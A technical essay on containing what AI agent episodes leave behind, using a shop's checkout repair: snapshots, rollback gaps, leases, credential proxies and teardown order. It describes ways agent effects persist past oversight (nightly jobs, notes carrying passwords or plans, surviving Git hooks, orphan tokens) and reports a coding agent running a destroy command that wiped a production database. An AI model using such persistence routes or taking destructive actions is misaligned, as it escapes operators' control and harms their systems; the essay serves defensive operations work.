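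The operator needs to keep logs to see what happened. A log affects later episodes if a later agent reads it, so the operator can keep it where agents have no access. This is simpler than trying to make one record both preserve the history and leave later episodes unaffected. Ding and colleagues point out that a history nobody can alter is useful for auditing but makes a genuine request for deletion hard to honour.

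Some of what an episode leaves behind changes class over time, so an operator usually has more options the sooner it acts. The shop can delete the transcript of the checkout repair while it is in the shop's own storage. If a vendor also holds a copy, the shop has to ask the vendor to delete that copy. Once a developer has trained a model on the transcript, deleting it does not remove its influence from the model's weights. An email also changes class as it goes from a draft in the sandbox to a message in a customer's inbox to something the customer has read.

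### The nine items sorted

In the shop's case, the nine items sort as follows.

| Item | Class | Who controls it | Action at the end of the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Changed files and packages | Restore | The shop, in the sandbox | Save the fix for review, then destroy the sandbox |
| 2. Background process | Restore | The shop, in the sandbox | Stop it by destroying the sandbox |
| 3. Test server | Revoke | The shop, in its cloud account | Delete the server and its storage |
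| 4. Access token | Revoke | The shop, in its code-hosting account | Cancel the token |
| 5. Nightly job | Revoke | The shop, in its scheduling account | Delete the schedule and stop any run in progress |
| 6. Proposed code change | Revoke | The shop, in its code-hosting account | Have a developer accept or reject it |
| 7. $40 refund | Request or offset | The payment company and the customer | Keep it if correct, otherwise ask for the money back |
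| 8. Emails to 12 customers | Request or offset the messages; nothing for what people learned | The customers and their email providers | Send a correction if anything was wrong |
| 9. Note in the memory store | Revoke | The shop, in its memory store | Delete it, or check it and keep it |

Destroying the sandbox deals with only two of the nine things the episode left behind. Five are in the shop's own accounts, and the remaining two have reached other people.

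Docker lets users set a timer of 1 to 24 hours on its cloud sandboxes and choose whether the sandbox then stops or is deleted along with its files. Stopping it ends every process inside, including background ones. In the example, stopping the sandbox would end the test orders but leave the changed files on the disk.

The class shows what the shop can do but doesn't determine what it should do. The shop wants to keep the proposed code change if it works, because the job was to produce that change, and wants the refund to stand if the customer really paid twice.

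Whether to keep the note is harder to decide. Its general rule is based on a single fault, and could make the next agent waste an hour searching the discount code for a problem that is somewhere else. But memory can also save time. In Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, a customer who let agents remember common issues across sessions reports 30 percent faster document verification. A testimonial on a vendor's page is weak evidence of the size of the benefit, but some benefit seems plausible.

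### The nightly job

The nightly job is the clearest case of a short-lived agent leaving behind a long-lived one, because the agent that created it had two hours and the job has no end date. The background process places the same test order every minute, but the nightly job calls a language model, so its actions depend on what it finds. With the necessary access, it could edit code, email customers, rent another server or create more jobs.

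Setting up such a job doesn't require unusual skill. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announces scheduled agents as an ordinary product feature for work such as a nightly data sync. The service starts a new session at each scheduled time. An agent with access to the scheduling interface could set up a scheduled job with a few commands.

An operator who checks one episode at a time can easily miss a job that starts a new run every night. Each run starts in a fresh sandbox, does its work and stops. After a year, there have been 365 short runs, and the sandbox may have been reset properly after each one, but nothing has ended the series. If each run also reads the previous run's notes and adds its own, the runs can continue a single project for months, even though none lasts more than a few minutes.

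The first agent's four o'clock deadline doesn't apply to the model that runs each night. That model has its own instructions to "look for new faults", a task with no end point.

According to Anthropic's *Scheduled deployments*, a spending cap applies to each run separately, not to the whole series, so a nightly job with a $20 cap could spend about $7,300 in a year. Pausing the schedule stops future scheduled runs, but runs already under way continue, and a user can still start new ones by hand. Archiving ends the schedule permanently, but the operator should still check for a run in progress.

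The shop should deal with this job early because the job can recreate the other items. If the shop deletes the note but leaves the job running, a new note may appear the next morning. If nightly checks are still a good idea, an employee can approve them as separate work, with an end date and only the access the checks need. The shop can then treat each night's run as an episode with its own list.

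## Restoring or destroying the environment

Item 1 of the checkout repair is the changed files and packages, and item 2 is the background process that places test orders. Both are inside the sandbox, so the shop can clear them without anyone else's help. It can destroy the sandbox and create a new one, restore a snapshot of the whole sandbox, or undo only selected changes.

To destroy and recreate the environment, the shop copies out the fix, deletes the sandbox and starts another from an image, which is a stored copy of an operating system and tools. Everything the shop didn't copy out disappears, including the background process. According to *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026), starting a fresh Docker container takes from hundreds of milliseconds to seconds. Installing the shop's packages takes longer, but this step is unnecessary if the image already contains them.

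The shop can restore a whole snapshot by returning the sandbox at four o'clock to the state it saved at two. This erases everything the agent did in between, so the result is much like a new sandbox. A snapshot from three o'clock would contain whatever the agent had done by then. If it also includes the memory of running programs, and the test orders had already begun, restoring it starts them again. Restoring takes between a few milliseconds and several seconds, depending on the system.

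Undoing selected changes makes sense when the operator wants to keep later work. Suppose the shop finds out on Friday that the agent changed a timeout setting during Tuesday's episode, and the shop's developers have worked in the same environment since. Restoring Tuesday's snapshot would erase three days of their work. Changing the setting back takes almost no time, but the shop needs to know the old value, and any changes it hasn't found will remain.

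### Copy-on-write

Copying a whole disk for every snapshot would be slow, and nearly all of the copy would match the original. In the bug-fixing runs that Dong and colleagues measured, the average step changed about 0.005 percent of the stored files and 12 percent of the memory. Copy-on-write instead copies data only when a program changes it.

Dong and colleagues' system, DeltaBox, uses a stack of layers to do this for files. Suppose the sandbox starts with an empty writable layer on top of a read-only layer that contains the shop's code.

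1. At 2:10 the agent edits the checkout file. The system copies the file into the writable layer and changes the copy. Programs look in the top layer first, so they see the new version.
2. At 2:30 the operator takes a snapshot. The system makes the top layer read-only and adds a new empty layer above it, without copying any files.
3. At 2:50 the agent edits the file again, and the change goes into the new top layer.
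4. At 3:00 the operator restores the 2:30 snapshot. The system takes the top layer off the stack and puts an empty one in its place, so programs see the 2:30 version again.

Switching layers took 0.19 milliseconds, regardless of how far back the snapshot was. OverlayFS, the standard Linux software for layered files, can't switch layers while programs are using the files, because it fixes the stack of layers when the system first attaches it. Changing the stack requires restarting the agent's programs, which took 0.4 to 17 seconds in these tests. Dong and colleagues modified OverlayFS to remove this restriction. They also store the layers on a file system that can share unchanged parts of a file, so a small edit to a large file copies only the 4-kilobyte blocks it changes.

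### Saving running programs

A copy of the disk leaves out what running programs hold in memory, such as their variables, the files they have open and the point they have reached. DeltaBox saves the contents of memory as well.

The system waits until the agent has finished an action and is waiting for the model's next reply. It then duplicates the agent's process and freezes the duplicate. The two processes share memory until one of them changes something (copy-on-write again). In the background, a tool called CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore In Userspace) writes a second copy to disk in case the system later has to discard the frozen one to free memory. To restore the snapshot, the system kills the current process, switches the file layers, duplicates the frozen process and lets the new duplicate run from the instruction right after the snapshot.

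The frozen duplicate works only if the agent's process has no other threads or child processes when DeltaBox takes the snapshot. Otherwise, DeltaBox relies on the copy on disk, which includes all of them. If the agent had already started a test-order process, the snapshot would include it. A developer who wants to resume work would want that process kept, but the shop wants it gone at four o'clock.

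Dong and colleagues compared DeltaBox with five alternatives, using recorded runs in which an agent searched for a bug fix by trying different paths and backtracking. The times are averages in milliseconds.

| Method | Save | Restore |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the files, then restart the agent and repeat its commands | 313 | 14,221 |
| Snapshot the virtual machine with Firecracker | 648 | 2,568 |
| Copy the files and save processes with CRIU | 568 | 610 |
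| CubeSandbox | 840 | 644 |
| E2B | 1,072 | 425 |
| DeltaBox | 10.8 | 1.9 |

Firecracker is software for running small virtual machines, and CubeSandbox and E2B are sandbox systems that save a whole virtual machine each time. DeltaBox takes 9.3 milliseconds to restore if it has already discarded the frozen duplicate. The developers took these measurements on their own server, but the differences are too large for that to matter much.

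In the slowest method, copying files takes only 4 percent of the restore time, restarting the agent and reloading its search indexes takes 45 percent, and repeating the earlier commands takes 51 percent. A new episode has no earlier commands to repeat, so starting one should take less time than the restores in the table.

Restore speed matters a lot to a search that backtracks constantly. These runs averaged about 28 restores each, which would take more than six minutes in total with the slowest method and about a twentieth of a second with DeltaBox. But an operator ends an episode only once, and the slowest method's fourteen seconds is about 0.2 percent of the shop's two-hour episode. Speed is therefore a weak reason to restore a snapshot at the end instead of destroying the sandbox.

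### Files and processes out of step

The operator has to restore files and processes to the same point in time. If the operator restores only the files, a program that is still running may have file contents in memory that are no longer on the disk. A process restored without its files resumes with files that have changed since its state was saved.

Suppose the shop restores its two o'clock files but leaves every process running. The test-order script disappears from the disk, but the running process has usually loaded it into memory already, so the process keeps placing an order every minute. If it also writes its results to a file, it creates a new file in the folder the shop has just cleaned. Anyone who inspects only the files will find no script to explain this.

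Resets commonly restore only files. According to Dong and colleagues, the coding agents SWE-agent and OpenHands reset the code in the sandbox with Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code. Git does not affect running processes.

The remedy is to stop the processes before restoring the files. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stops the whole container, restores the files, and then restarts the saved processes. To take a snapshot, the system freezes every process in the container until it has saved both the files and the memory, so nothing can change in between.

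### The cost of frequent snapshots

An operator may want to save the sandbox after every command, so that undoing a mistake loses only one step of work. Guo and colleagues tested this on nine system-administration tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. Planarian, a snapshot system, took a snapshot after every tool call and rolled back once at the end, which made the tasks take 1 percent longer. Exporting a full snapshot each time made them take 20 percent longer. On 16 tasks that involved building and configuring software, Planarian added less than 3 percent to the running time, while full snapshots added 59 percent.

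Planarian saves only what has changed since the previous snapshot, and does so while the agent waits for the model. Guo and colleagues replayed recorded runs with their original waiting times. A faster model would leave less time to save snapshots during the wait, so the overhead would probably rise. Restoring a running program's memory is also harder to speed up than restoring files. With 8 gigabytes of data, Planarian rolled back files 67 times as fast as the full-snapshot system, but memory only 4 times as fast, because it still had to rebuild a large process.

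*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a simpler design, which runs read-only commands directly and blocks any command on a list of destructive ones. Before running any other command, the system copies the project folder. It restores the copy if the command fails and deletes it if the command succeeds. In a test with 20 deliberate failures, every rollback succeeded.

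Yan reports an overhead of 14.5 percent, but the paper's timings don't support this. Installing a package took 4.69 seconds directly and 6.51 seconds with the copy, about 39 percent longer. The folder was only 250 megabytes, and a larger one would cause a longer delay.

The larger problem for an operator is that most of what an episode leaves behind comes from commands that succeeded, which this design does not undo. In the shop's case, the agent's installations worked and its background process started without an error, so the system would have deleted the copies and cleared neither of the two items.

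### What a rewind misses

A rollback restores only the state that its developers chose to save. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) openly acknowledge gaps in their system, which lets a stuck agent return to an earlier point in its task. The system saves the workspace (the project folder) after every model call and tool call.

| What the agent changed | After a rewind |
|---|---|
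| Ordinary files in the workspace | Back to the earlier version |
| Caches and build folders | Deleted |
| Files of settings and secrets, such as .env | Still as the agent left them |
| Git history at the top of the workspace | Still as the agent left it |
| Git history in a subfolder | Back to the earlier version, from a separate copy |
| Empty folders, and most file permissions | Not restored |
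| Processes and other state outside the workspace | Still as the agent left them |
| Requests to outside services | Not undone |

Leaving secrets out of snapshots avoids storing extra copies of passwords. But programs often read a .env file when they start, so if the snapshot leaves that file out, a setting the agent changed there can affect the next episode.

The gap in the Git history is more serious. Git keeps its records in a hidden folder that can also contain hooks, which are small scripts that Git runs automatically, for example when somebody saves a new version. An agent could add a hook there, and it would still run after a rewind. The gap hardly affected Zhuang and colleagues' results because only 2 of their 82 test tasks had a Git repository at the top of the workspace, but a shop that gives an agent a copy of its code will often have one there.

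DeltaBox saves the files in the task's code repository but not files elsewhere in the virtual machine, so some of the packages in item 1 could survive a rollback. It also runs many attempts in the same virtual machine and doesn't roll back the kernel they share or the program that handles their network connections. Like AgentRewind, it can't reverse a change in another company's system.

This matters little to a developer who wants an agent to recover from a bad step. But when a rollback is meant to enforce the end of an episode, anything it misses gives the agent a way to affect what happens afterward.

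### Undoing selected changes

Selective undo needs a record of the old state. If an agent changes a timeout from 30 seconds to 60, the operator can restore the old value only if it was stored somewhere. If the agent added a setting that didn't exist before, the record must show that, because undoing the change then means deleting the setting. When changes depend on each other, the operator also has to undo them in reverse order.

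*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can write such undo steps themselves. The researchers gave a model 600 tasks that required changes to an agent's own harness, such as its settings, prompts and tools. The model produced a useful change in 478 tasks, but in 197 of those (about 41 percent), its undo steps failed when tested from a range of starting states.

When asked to correct the 197 failures, with feedback on what had gone wrong, the model corrected none of them, mainly because its undo commands could not restore files, network connections or the order of certain components. With a larger set of commands, it corrected 180.

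A simpler method did better still. It saves only the parts of the harness that a change touches and later restores them. Sah and colleagues compared the two methods in cases where other changes had followed the one being undone. When the later changes affected a different part of the harness, the simple method succeeded in all 300 tasks and EvoUndo in 243. When they affected the same part, the simple method succeeded in 159 and EvoUndo in 131. EvoUndo never succeeded where the simple method failed. An operator who can save the old values should therefore do that instead of asking a model to work out how to reverse its changes.

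Even the simple method failed in nearly half of the cases where the changes affected the same part. Such cases are hard for any method, because restoring the old state can overwrite the later change.

Selective undo also depends on a complete list of what changed. Sah and colleagues' EvoUndo doesn't rely on the model's own list. It compares the state before and after each change, and in one test it caught all 300 effects that the researchers had deliberately left off the lists. That test ran in a simulation whose whole state the software could inspect. A real sandbox has far more places where a change could go unnoticed, and EvoUndo doesn't cover unmanaged processes or outside services.

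### Resetting the environment and resetting the agent

A harness that runs outside the sandbox keeps its history through a reset. If the harness runs inside, as it can with DeltaBox, restoring the sandbox's processes also reverts the harness's memory to its earlier state.

Some systems carry information across a reset on purpose. Planarian restores the environment but keeps the agent's conversation history, and adds a description of the restored state and of what earlier attempts did. Guo and colleagues tried this on the platform game Mario, where an agent that could roll back after dying scored 15 times as high as an agent without snapshots. Taking snapshots without allowing rollback also raised the score, perhaps by changing the game's timing, so rollback explains only part of the gain.

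AgentRewind has the agent write a note to its earlier self, then removes the later part of the conversation. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, agents using the full system completed 87.8 percent of the 82 tasks. They completed 51.2 percent without the note, 65.9 percent when the old conversation was left in place, and 43.9 percent when the files were left as they were.

The drop from 87.8 to 51.2 percent probably overstates how much notes help in general. Zhuang and colleagues ran the model at temperature 0, where it gives nearly the same answer each time it receives the same input. An agent that returns to an earlier point without a note has the same conversation and files, so it is likely to repeat its mistake. The experiment also measures only how much it helps to remember a failed attempt at the same task. It provides little evidence about what the shop would lose if the agent handling tomorrow's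 tax problem had no record of today's checkout fault.

A note like this can carry information past the end of an episode, since the agent can write whatever it likes in it, including a password, the address of a server it rented or the next step of a plan. Carrying the note from one attempt to the next between two and four o'clock doesn't breach the boundary as long as the operator treats all the attempts as one episode and deletes the note at four. If the operator counts each attempt as a separate episode, information passes between episodes every time the note is carried over.

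An operator can also pass lessons from a failed attempt to the next one without letting the agent write them. Zhuang and colleagues tested a method that resets the files, clears the conversation and gives the next attempt a report on the failed one. A program writes the report from the test results, including which check failed and how many passed. The agent has much less control over this report, although it includes log extracts that may contain text the agent produced. Agents using this method completed 78.0 percent of the tasks, compared with 62.2 percent for agents that carried on after each failure.

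On Terminal-Bench, however, agents that restarted this way scored 70.8 percent, while those that carried on scored 78.7 percent. A restart also discards correct work. In one of Zhuang and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to repair an astronomy software library and make a catalogue of image files without altering six deliberately broken ones. The agent that carried on overwrote the broken files and couldn't recreate them exactly. The agent that restarted got them back every time but lost its repairs to the library, and none of its 26 restarts completed the task. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the point just before it made the catalogue, which kept the repairs and recovered the files.

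### Ended but not erased

A run can end without its data being deleted. Docker's timer can stop a sandbox without deleting its files, and an idle sandbox may only be paused. Guo and colleagues mention that E2B and another provider, Daytona, keep persistent snapshots from which customers can create new sandboxes. They also mention Agent Sandbox, a project for the container-management software Kubernetes that can pause idle sandboxes and resume them later. These features are convenient for a customer who wants to continue the next day, but if the shop pauses its sandbox at four, the test orders stop only until somebody resumes it.

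Deleting the sandbox doesn't necessarily delete its snapshots, which may contain data that the agent deleted. Suppose the agent saves a customer's address in a file at 2:20, the operator takes a snapshot at 2:30 and the agent deletes the file at 2:40. With copy-on-write, the deletion affects only the newest layer, so the address is still in the layer that the system froze at 2:30, and restoring that snapshot brings the file back. A memory snapshot can also contain any password that a program was using at the time.

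Systems built for backtracking keep such copies so that they can return to an earlier state. DeltaBox keeps a snapshot for as long as the search might return to it. It then frees the memory but deletes the copy of the process on disk only when storage runs short. AgentRewind keeps the saved versions of the workspace and a log of every model call and tool call, including those from attempts the agent abandoned.

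An unused copy has no effect on the next episode, and the shop may want to keep some copies as evidence. A copy can affect a later episode if an agent can read it or the software resumes from it by default, so the shop should store copies as carefully as its logs and delete those it doesn't need. The shop should check its provider's rules for stopped sandboxes, paused sandboxes and snapshots separately, since a time limit on one may not apply to the others.

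### The method for a strict boundary

An operator that wants a strict boundary between episodes should destroy the whole sandbox and start the next episode from an image that no agent has changed. If the operator instead undoes changes selectively, any change it overlooks will survive into the next episode. Destroying the sandbox also deletes any file the operator forgot to save, but somebody will usually notice a missing file within days, whereas an unwanted process or a changed setting can go unnoticed for months.

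Restoring a snapshot from before the episode can work as well as destroying the sandbox, but only if the snapshot covers every disk and the memory of every process. The gaps in DeltaBox and AgentRewind show how easily a system can miss some of this state. An operator who destroys the sandbox doesn't have to work out what the snapshot left out.

The shop should also give each episode its own virtual machine, because destroying the machine also destroys its kernel. Containers share a kernel, so if an agent altered it, destroying the agent's container would not undo the change.

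Snapshots are still useful during the episode, which ends at four o'clock. If the agent breaks something at 2:50, it can restore the 2:30 snapshot, keep its correct work and carry over a note about the mistake. At four, the shop stops every process, copies the fix and the logs to storage that the agent can't write to, and destroys the virtual machine. It then deletes the episode's snapshots and notes and starts the next episode with an empty conversation.

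The starting image needs protection too. If the shop saved setup time by making the new image from a sandbox where an agent had already installed everything, every later episode would start with whatever else that agent had left there, and resets would not remove it. It is safer to build the image from a list of packages and versions that a person has approved, and to rebuild it from that list whenever something needs updating.

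## Revoking credentials and created resources

When the shop destroys the sandbox at four o'clock, the test server (item 3) keeps running, and the access token (item 4) still lets it fetch the shop's code. The nightly job (item 5) will start at its usual hour. All three are in the shop's own accounts, so the shop can end them without asking anyone, but it has to end each one separately.

The obvious method is a clean-up list. Each time the agent creates something, the harness records how to remove it, and a program removes everything on the list when the episode ends. Yan proposes a version of this as future work, in which, if an agent starts a cloud server and a later check fails, the system should restore the files and also tell the cloud provider to shut the server down. The system therefore needs a way to reverse every call it lets the agent make.

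A clean-up list also works only if the clean-up program finishes. If the program crashes halfway or loses its network connection, everything it hadn't reached stays in place.

### Leases

A lease is a right or resource that expires unless somebody renews it. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed them for workstations that keep local copies of files from a shared server. A workstation that reads a file gets a lease on it for, say, ten seconds. During that time, the server won't let anyone change the file without the workstation's approval, so the workstation can use its copy without checking whether the file has changed.

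If the workstation crashes, it can't approve the change, so the server waits until the ten seconds are up and then accepts it. The server doesn't need to hear from the workstation or find out whether it has failed.

The same reasoning applies to an agent's token. If the clean-up program crashes, nobody renews the token and it stops working. Gray and Cheriton trust the workstation to stop using its copy when the lease ends, but an operator shouldn't trust an agent to do this, so the service that accepts the token has to check the expiry time on every use. That service also needs an accurate clock, because a clock that falls five minutes behind during a 15-minute lease extends it to 20 minutes.

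Suppose the shop gives the token a 15-minute lease and the harness renews it every four minutes. The last renewal before the episode ends is at 3:56. If the clean-up program then fails, the token expires at 4:11. As long as renewals stop when the episode ends, the token stays valid for at most 15 minutes after a failed clean-up, regardless of when the last renewal happened.

A token without an expiry date keeps working until someone finds and revokes it, which could take up to 90 days if the shop reviews its tokens every 90 days. Such tokens are common. According to Google Cloud's *Create and delete service account keys*, the keys that programs use to log in to its services never expire by default, although an organisation can set a limit.

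The difference between tokens that expire and tokens that don't grows with the number of episodes. If an operator runs 1,000 episodes a day and its clean-up program fails in 1 percent of them, it leaves ten stray tokens a day. With 15-minute leases, an average of about 0.1 stray tokens would work at any moment, compared with 3,650 after a year without expiry.

Shorter leases need more frequent renewal. In Gray and Cheriton's measurements, a ten-second lease cut file-checking traffic to a tenth of its level without a lease, and longer leases reduced it only a little further. Tokens involve the same trade-off, though those figures don't apply to them. With a 15-minute lease and renewals every four minutes, the harness can miss two renewals in a row without interrupting the agent. With a one-minute lease, a two-minute fault in the renewal service would cut the agent off mid-task.

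The agent must not be able to renew its own lease, or a background process could keep the token valid indefinitely. HashiCorp's *Tokens* explains that Vault, a widely used system for storing and issuing credentials, can issue a token that lasts as long as something keeps renewing it in time. Vault can also set a maximum lifetime that no renewal can extend. The shop could set this to two hours, so that the token stops working at four. It would still want the 15-minute lease so that, if the agent finishes at 2:40, the token expires soon afterward instead of lasting until four.

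Revoking a credential isn't always faster than waiting for it to expire. In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon deleted ten Google API keys and found that they still worked for between about 8 and 23 minutes, with a median of around 16, because the deletion reached Google's servers gradually. The delay varies by type of key, and those for service accounts stopped working in about five seconds. An expiry date avoids the delay if each server can read the date from the token itself. Leon works for a company that sells security software, but the test is simple, and Google replied that the delay is a known property of the system.

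### Leases on servers and whole accounts

An expired token stops working because the service refuses to accept it, but a rented server doesn't normally stop by itself. Putting a lease on a server therefore requires a program that deletes it when the time is up.

That program can also fail, but it can run more than once. CDDO's *Lease Lifecycle* (2026), from a British government technology office, documents a monitor that checks on a schedule whether each lease has exceeded its time or budget. The monitor runs separately from the software that handles users' requests. If one check fails, the next can catch the same overdue server, whereas a program that runs only at the end of an episode has no later check.

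That system, Innovation Sandbox from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, leases out whole cloud accounts. When a lease ends, a tool called AWS Nuke deletes everything the user created in the account. The system then checks the account and either returns it to the pool or quarantines it for someone to investigate. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Auto-nuke and redeploy development environments on weekly basis* describes a simpler system that wipes selected development accounts every Sunday night. The wipe includes anything people created by hand, so a leftover server there should last a week at most.

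If the shop decides to keep the nightly job, the job's end date works as a lease too.

### Keeping the key outside the sandbox

Credential brokering lets the agent use a key without holding it. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes one version, which would work as follows for the shop.

1. The agent sends an ordinary request, without a key, to the site that hosts the shop's code.
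2. A proxy outside the sandbox intercepts the request. A proxy is a program that passes network traffic on to its destination.
3. The proxy identifies the sandbox and checks whether its rules allow the request.
4. If they do, the proxy adds the key, forwards the request and returns the reply to the agent.

Most web traffic is encrypted, so the proxy has to decrypt each request before adding anything. Cloudflare creates a separate certificate for each sandbox so that programs inside it accept the proxy. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, documents a similar proxy.

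At four o'clock, the shop changes the proxy's rules to refuse every request from this sandbox. Cloudflare's system can do this while connections are open. The shop doesn't have to search the sandbox's files and snapshots for copies of the key, or replace a key that other episodes are using. It can also tighten the rules during the episode, for example by blocking downloads once the agent has installed its packages.

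Brokering credentials through a proxy doesn't remove the resources that an agent creates with its borrowed access. If the proxy lets the agent rent a server, the server remains after the episode ends. It runs outside the sandbox, so its traffic doesn't pass through the proxy. The agent can also get new credentials through the proxy. If it asks a code-hosting site for an access token, the site includes the token in its reply, and the proxy passes it to the agent unless a rule prevents this.

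*Everyone says computers now*, an essay from the hosting company Fly.io, distinguishes hiding a key from giving the agent a limited identity. If the hidden key belongs to an administrator, the agent can still do anything an administrator can. A limited identity also restricts the damage when the agent makes a permitted request by mistake. Fly.io sells a service of this kind, but the distinction holds for any broker.

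One of Cloudflare's examples blocks all but read-only requests. That would remove most of the problem, but it would also stop the agent from submitting its fix. A better rule for the shop would block only requests that create servers, tokens or schedules. The agent would ask the harness for these instead, and the harness could create them with a lease.

### Labelling resources by creator

The harness can also label each resource it creates with the episode number and the time the lease ends. At four o'clock, the clean-up program searches each of the shop's accounts for everything with that episode's label. This works even if the clean-up list is lost or incomplete.

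The agent shouldn't write the labels itself. It might forget one, or copy a production server's label along with its other settings when it sets up a test server. Some types of resource may not accept labels.

Giving each episode its own cloud account avoids these problems, because everything the agent creates there belongs to the episode. The shop can empty the account at the end without working out who made what. Some resources may still survive, because the cleaner deletes only the resource types it supports and skips those that belong to the leasing system, according to AWS's *Account Cleaner components*. AWS also warns that quarantined accounts may still contain resources that cost money.

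### The order of teardown

The order of these steps matters because some leftovers can recreate others.

| Step | Reason for doing it at this point | What can go wrong in another order |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop the agent | A working agent replaces what it needs | The shop deletes the test server, the agent sees its tests fail and it rents another |
| 2. Cut the sandbox's network | Background processes may still be running | A process uses a key in the minutes before its cancellation takes effect |
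| 3. Revoke credentials | The test server and the nightly job don't use the sandbox's network | The server uses its own access to create something while the clean-up is under way |
| 4. Remove schedules, then servers | By now, little is left that could recreate them | The nightly job starts during the clean-up and rents a new server |
| 5. Discard the disk | It may hold the only record of what the agent created | The shop no longer knows the server's name or which account it is in |

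An agent can cause the first of these failures without bad intentions. If it is still trying to fix the checkout, it will treat a missing test server as another fault to repair.

The clean-up program needs its own credentials. If it shares the agent's, step 3 locks it out before it can run step 4. Its credentials should also expire, since they can delete resources in several accounts.

Even short delays in revocation matter. Leon cites earlier work by Eduard Agavriloae, who found that deleted AWS access keys kept working for about four seconds, long enough to create new credentials. Stopping the agent and cutting its network first prevents anything in the sandbox from using a deleted key during those seconds, but the test server may have a copy and could still use it. Leon advises users to treat deleting a Google API key as a 30-minute operation, so if the agent had one, the shop should repeat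 step 4 at about half past four, before it discards the disk.

If the shop suspects that an outsider has the key, it should revoke the key immediately instead of stopping the agent first, because stopping the agent would not end the outsider's access.

### Missed descendants

A clean-up program can remove everything on its list and still miss what those things created, such as a credential issued from a key. According to Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page on deleting service account keys, deleting a key doesn't revoke the short-lived credentials already issued from it. If the agent uses a key at 3:55 to get a credential that lasts an hour, and the shop deletes the key at 4:00, the credential still works until 4:55.

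Vault handles this better by recording which token created which. When the shop revokes a token, Vault also revokes its children, their children and any leases they hold. According to HashiCorp, a token's children also expire when it does, even if they had longer lifetimes, so the 15-minute limit applies to every token descended from the first.

Some tokens survive when the shop revokes the others. A user with enough access can create an "orphan" token, which has no parent, and logging in to Vault by another method also produces one. HashiCorp's *token revoke* documents an option that cancels a token but leaves its children working. The shop should deny the agent the permissions needed to create orphans and make sure that its clean-up program doesn't use this option. Vault's records cover only what Vault issued, so if the agent used a Vault credential to create a separate token at the code-hosting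 site, the shop has to find and cancel that token itself.

If the test server rents a second server to share the load, the second may not have the episode's label. In that case, the clean-up program deletes the first server but leaves the second running. To find it, the shop can search the cloud account's log for everything the first server created, then for everything those resources created, and so on until nothing new appears. It's easier to give the test server no permission to rent anything.

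A job in another account is harder to find. Suppose the shop keeps its sales reports in a second cloud account, and the agent schedules the nightly job there to be near the data. A program that searches only the first account won't find the job, and wiping the first account won't delete it. The clean-up has to cover every account where the agent could create something, including any it could reach through another account. Afterwards, the shop can also compare its accounts with its records to look for anything left behind.

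### Deleting too much

The opposite error is deleting something that should have stayed. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who runs online data courses, describes making this error in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, published in his newsletter, alexeyondata.

On 26 February 2026, Grigorev was moving a website to AWS with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources and lists the ones it manages in a "state file". His Terraform setup also managed a live platform for his courses. Claude had advised keeping the two projects separate, but Grigorev combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

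Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. With no state file, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began creating duplicates. He stopped the run and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates, which it started to do one by one. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer so the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the folder, replacing the current state file with the old one, which listed the live platform.

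The agent then said it would run Terraform's "destroy" command because that would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting the resources individually. Grigorev thought this made sense and let it continue. The command deleted the network, the servers and the live database, which held two and a half years of students' work, along with the database's automatic backups. AWS support found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later. Fortune (2026) gives the same basic cause, a setup mistake on the new laptop that left the automation unable to distinguish the live system from what was safe to delete.

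Grigorev blames himself for relying too much on the agent, which seems fair, but having a person watching didn't prevent the deletion. He had considered the agent's reason for using the command but not the list of resources it would delete. An operator who approves deletions should see the name, age, and creator of every resource.

The state file was also the wrong list to use, because it listed the resources Terraform managed, and Grigorev wanted to delete only those it had created that evening. A safer clean-up program would delete a resource only if it had the episode's label and was created after the episode began, so it would have kept the live database, which met neither condition.

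Afterwards, Grigorev turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, and made backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night, an automated process restores a backup and checks that the database works. He now reviews every plan and runs the commands himself. He notes that somebody could still switch off the deletion protection on purpose, so it mainly guards against accidents. For stronger protection, an operator can give the clean-up program credentials that can't delete anything in production or change its protection.

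A broader rule for what to delete misses fewer descendants but is more likely to delete something important. Using a separate account for each episode eases this tradeoff, because production is kept elsewhere and the shop can delete everything in the episode's account.

If the accounts have to be shared, the shop can disable resources first and delete them later. At four o'clock it revokes the credentials, pauses the schedules and stops the servers, including any whose origin is unclear, unless they might belong to production. It keeps the stopped servers' disks for, say, a week before deleting them. If the clean-up program has stopped the wrong server, someone will probably complain within a day, and the shop can start it again with its data intact. Only the shop's own staff should be able to restart the servers. The shop also has to pay for the week of storage.

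## How much useful work has to persist, and how to let it out

A clean-up that removed all nine items of the checkout repair would also undo the repair. Some of an agent's work has to outlast the episode for the agent to be useful. How much has to last, and in what form, depends on the kind of work.

### Five kinds of lasting work

An answer is the easiest kind of work to keep. If the shop asks the agent which discount codes cause the most failed payments, the result is a short list, and the shop can destroy the sandbox as soon as somebody has the list.

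Documents and code are nearly as easy, because they are usually small files that the shop can copy out. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that the median code change at one software company was 61 lines long in April 2026, up from 35 in early 2025. The sandbox where an agent makes such a change may hold gigabytes of packages and test data that nobody needs afterwards.

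If the agent directly edits records in the shop's database, such as stock counts or customers' addresses, resetting the sandbox won't undo those edits. The agent can instead work on a copy and hand over a list of proposed edits, which a program applies to the database after somebody has checked them.

Checking a change first is better than undoing it later, because other people soon build on the changed record. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested ways of reversing agents' actions on files and small databases. Deleting a table that an agent had added could also erase a row that someone else had since put in it. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent started, so there was no sign that the row was missing.

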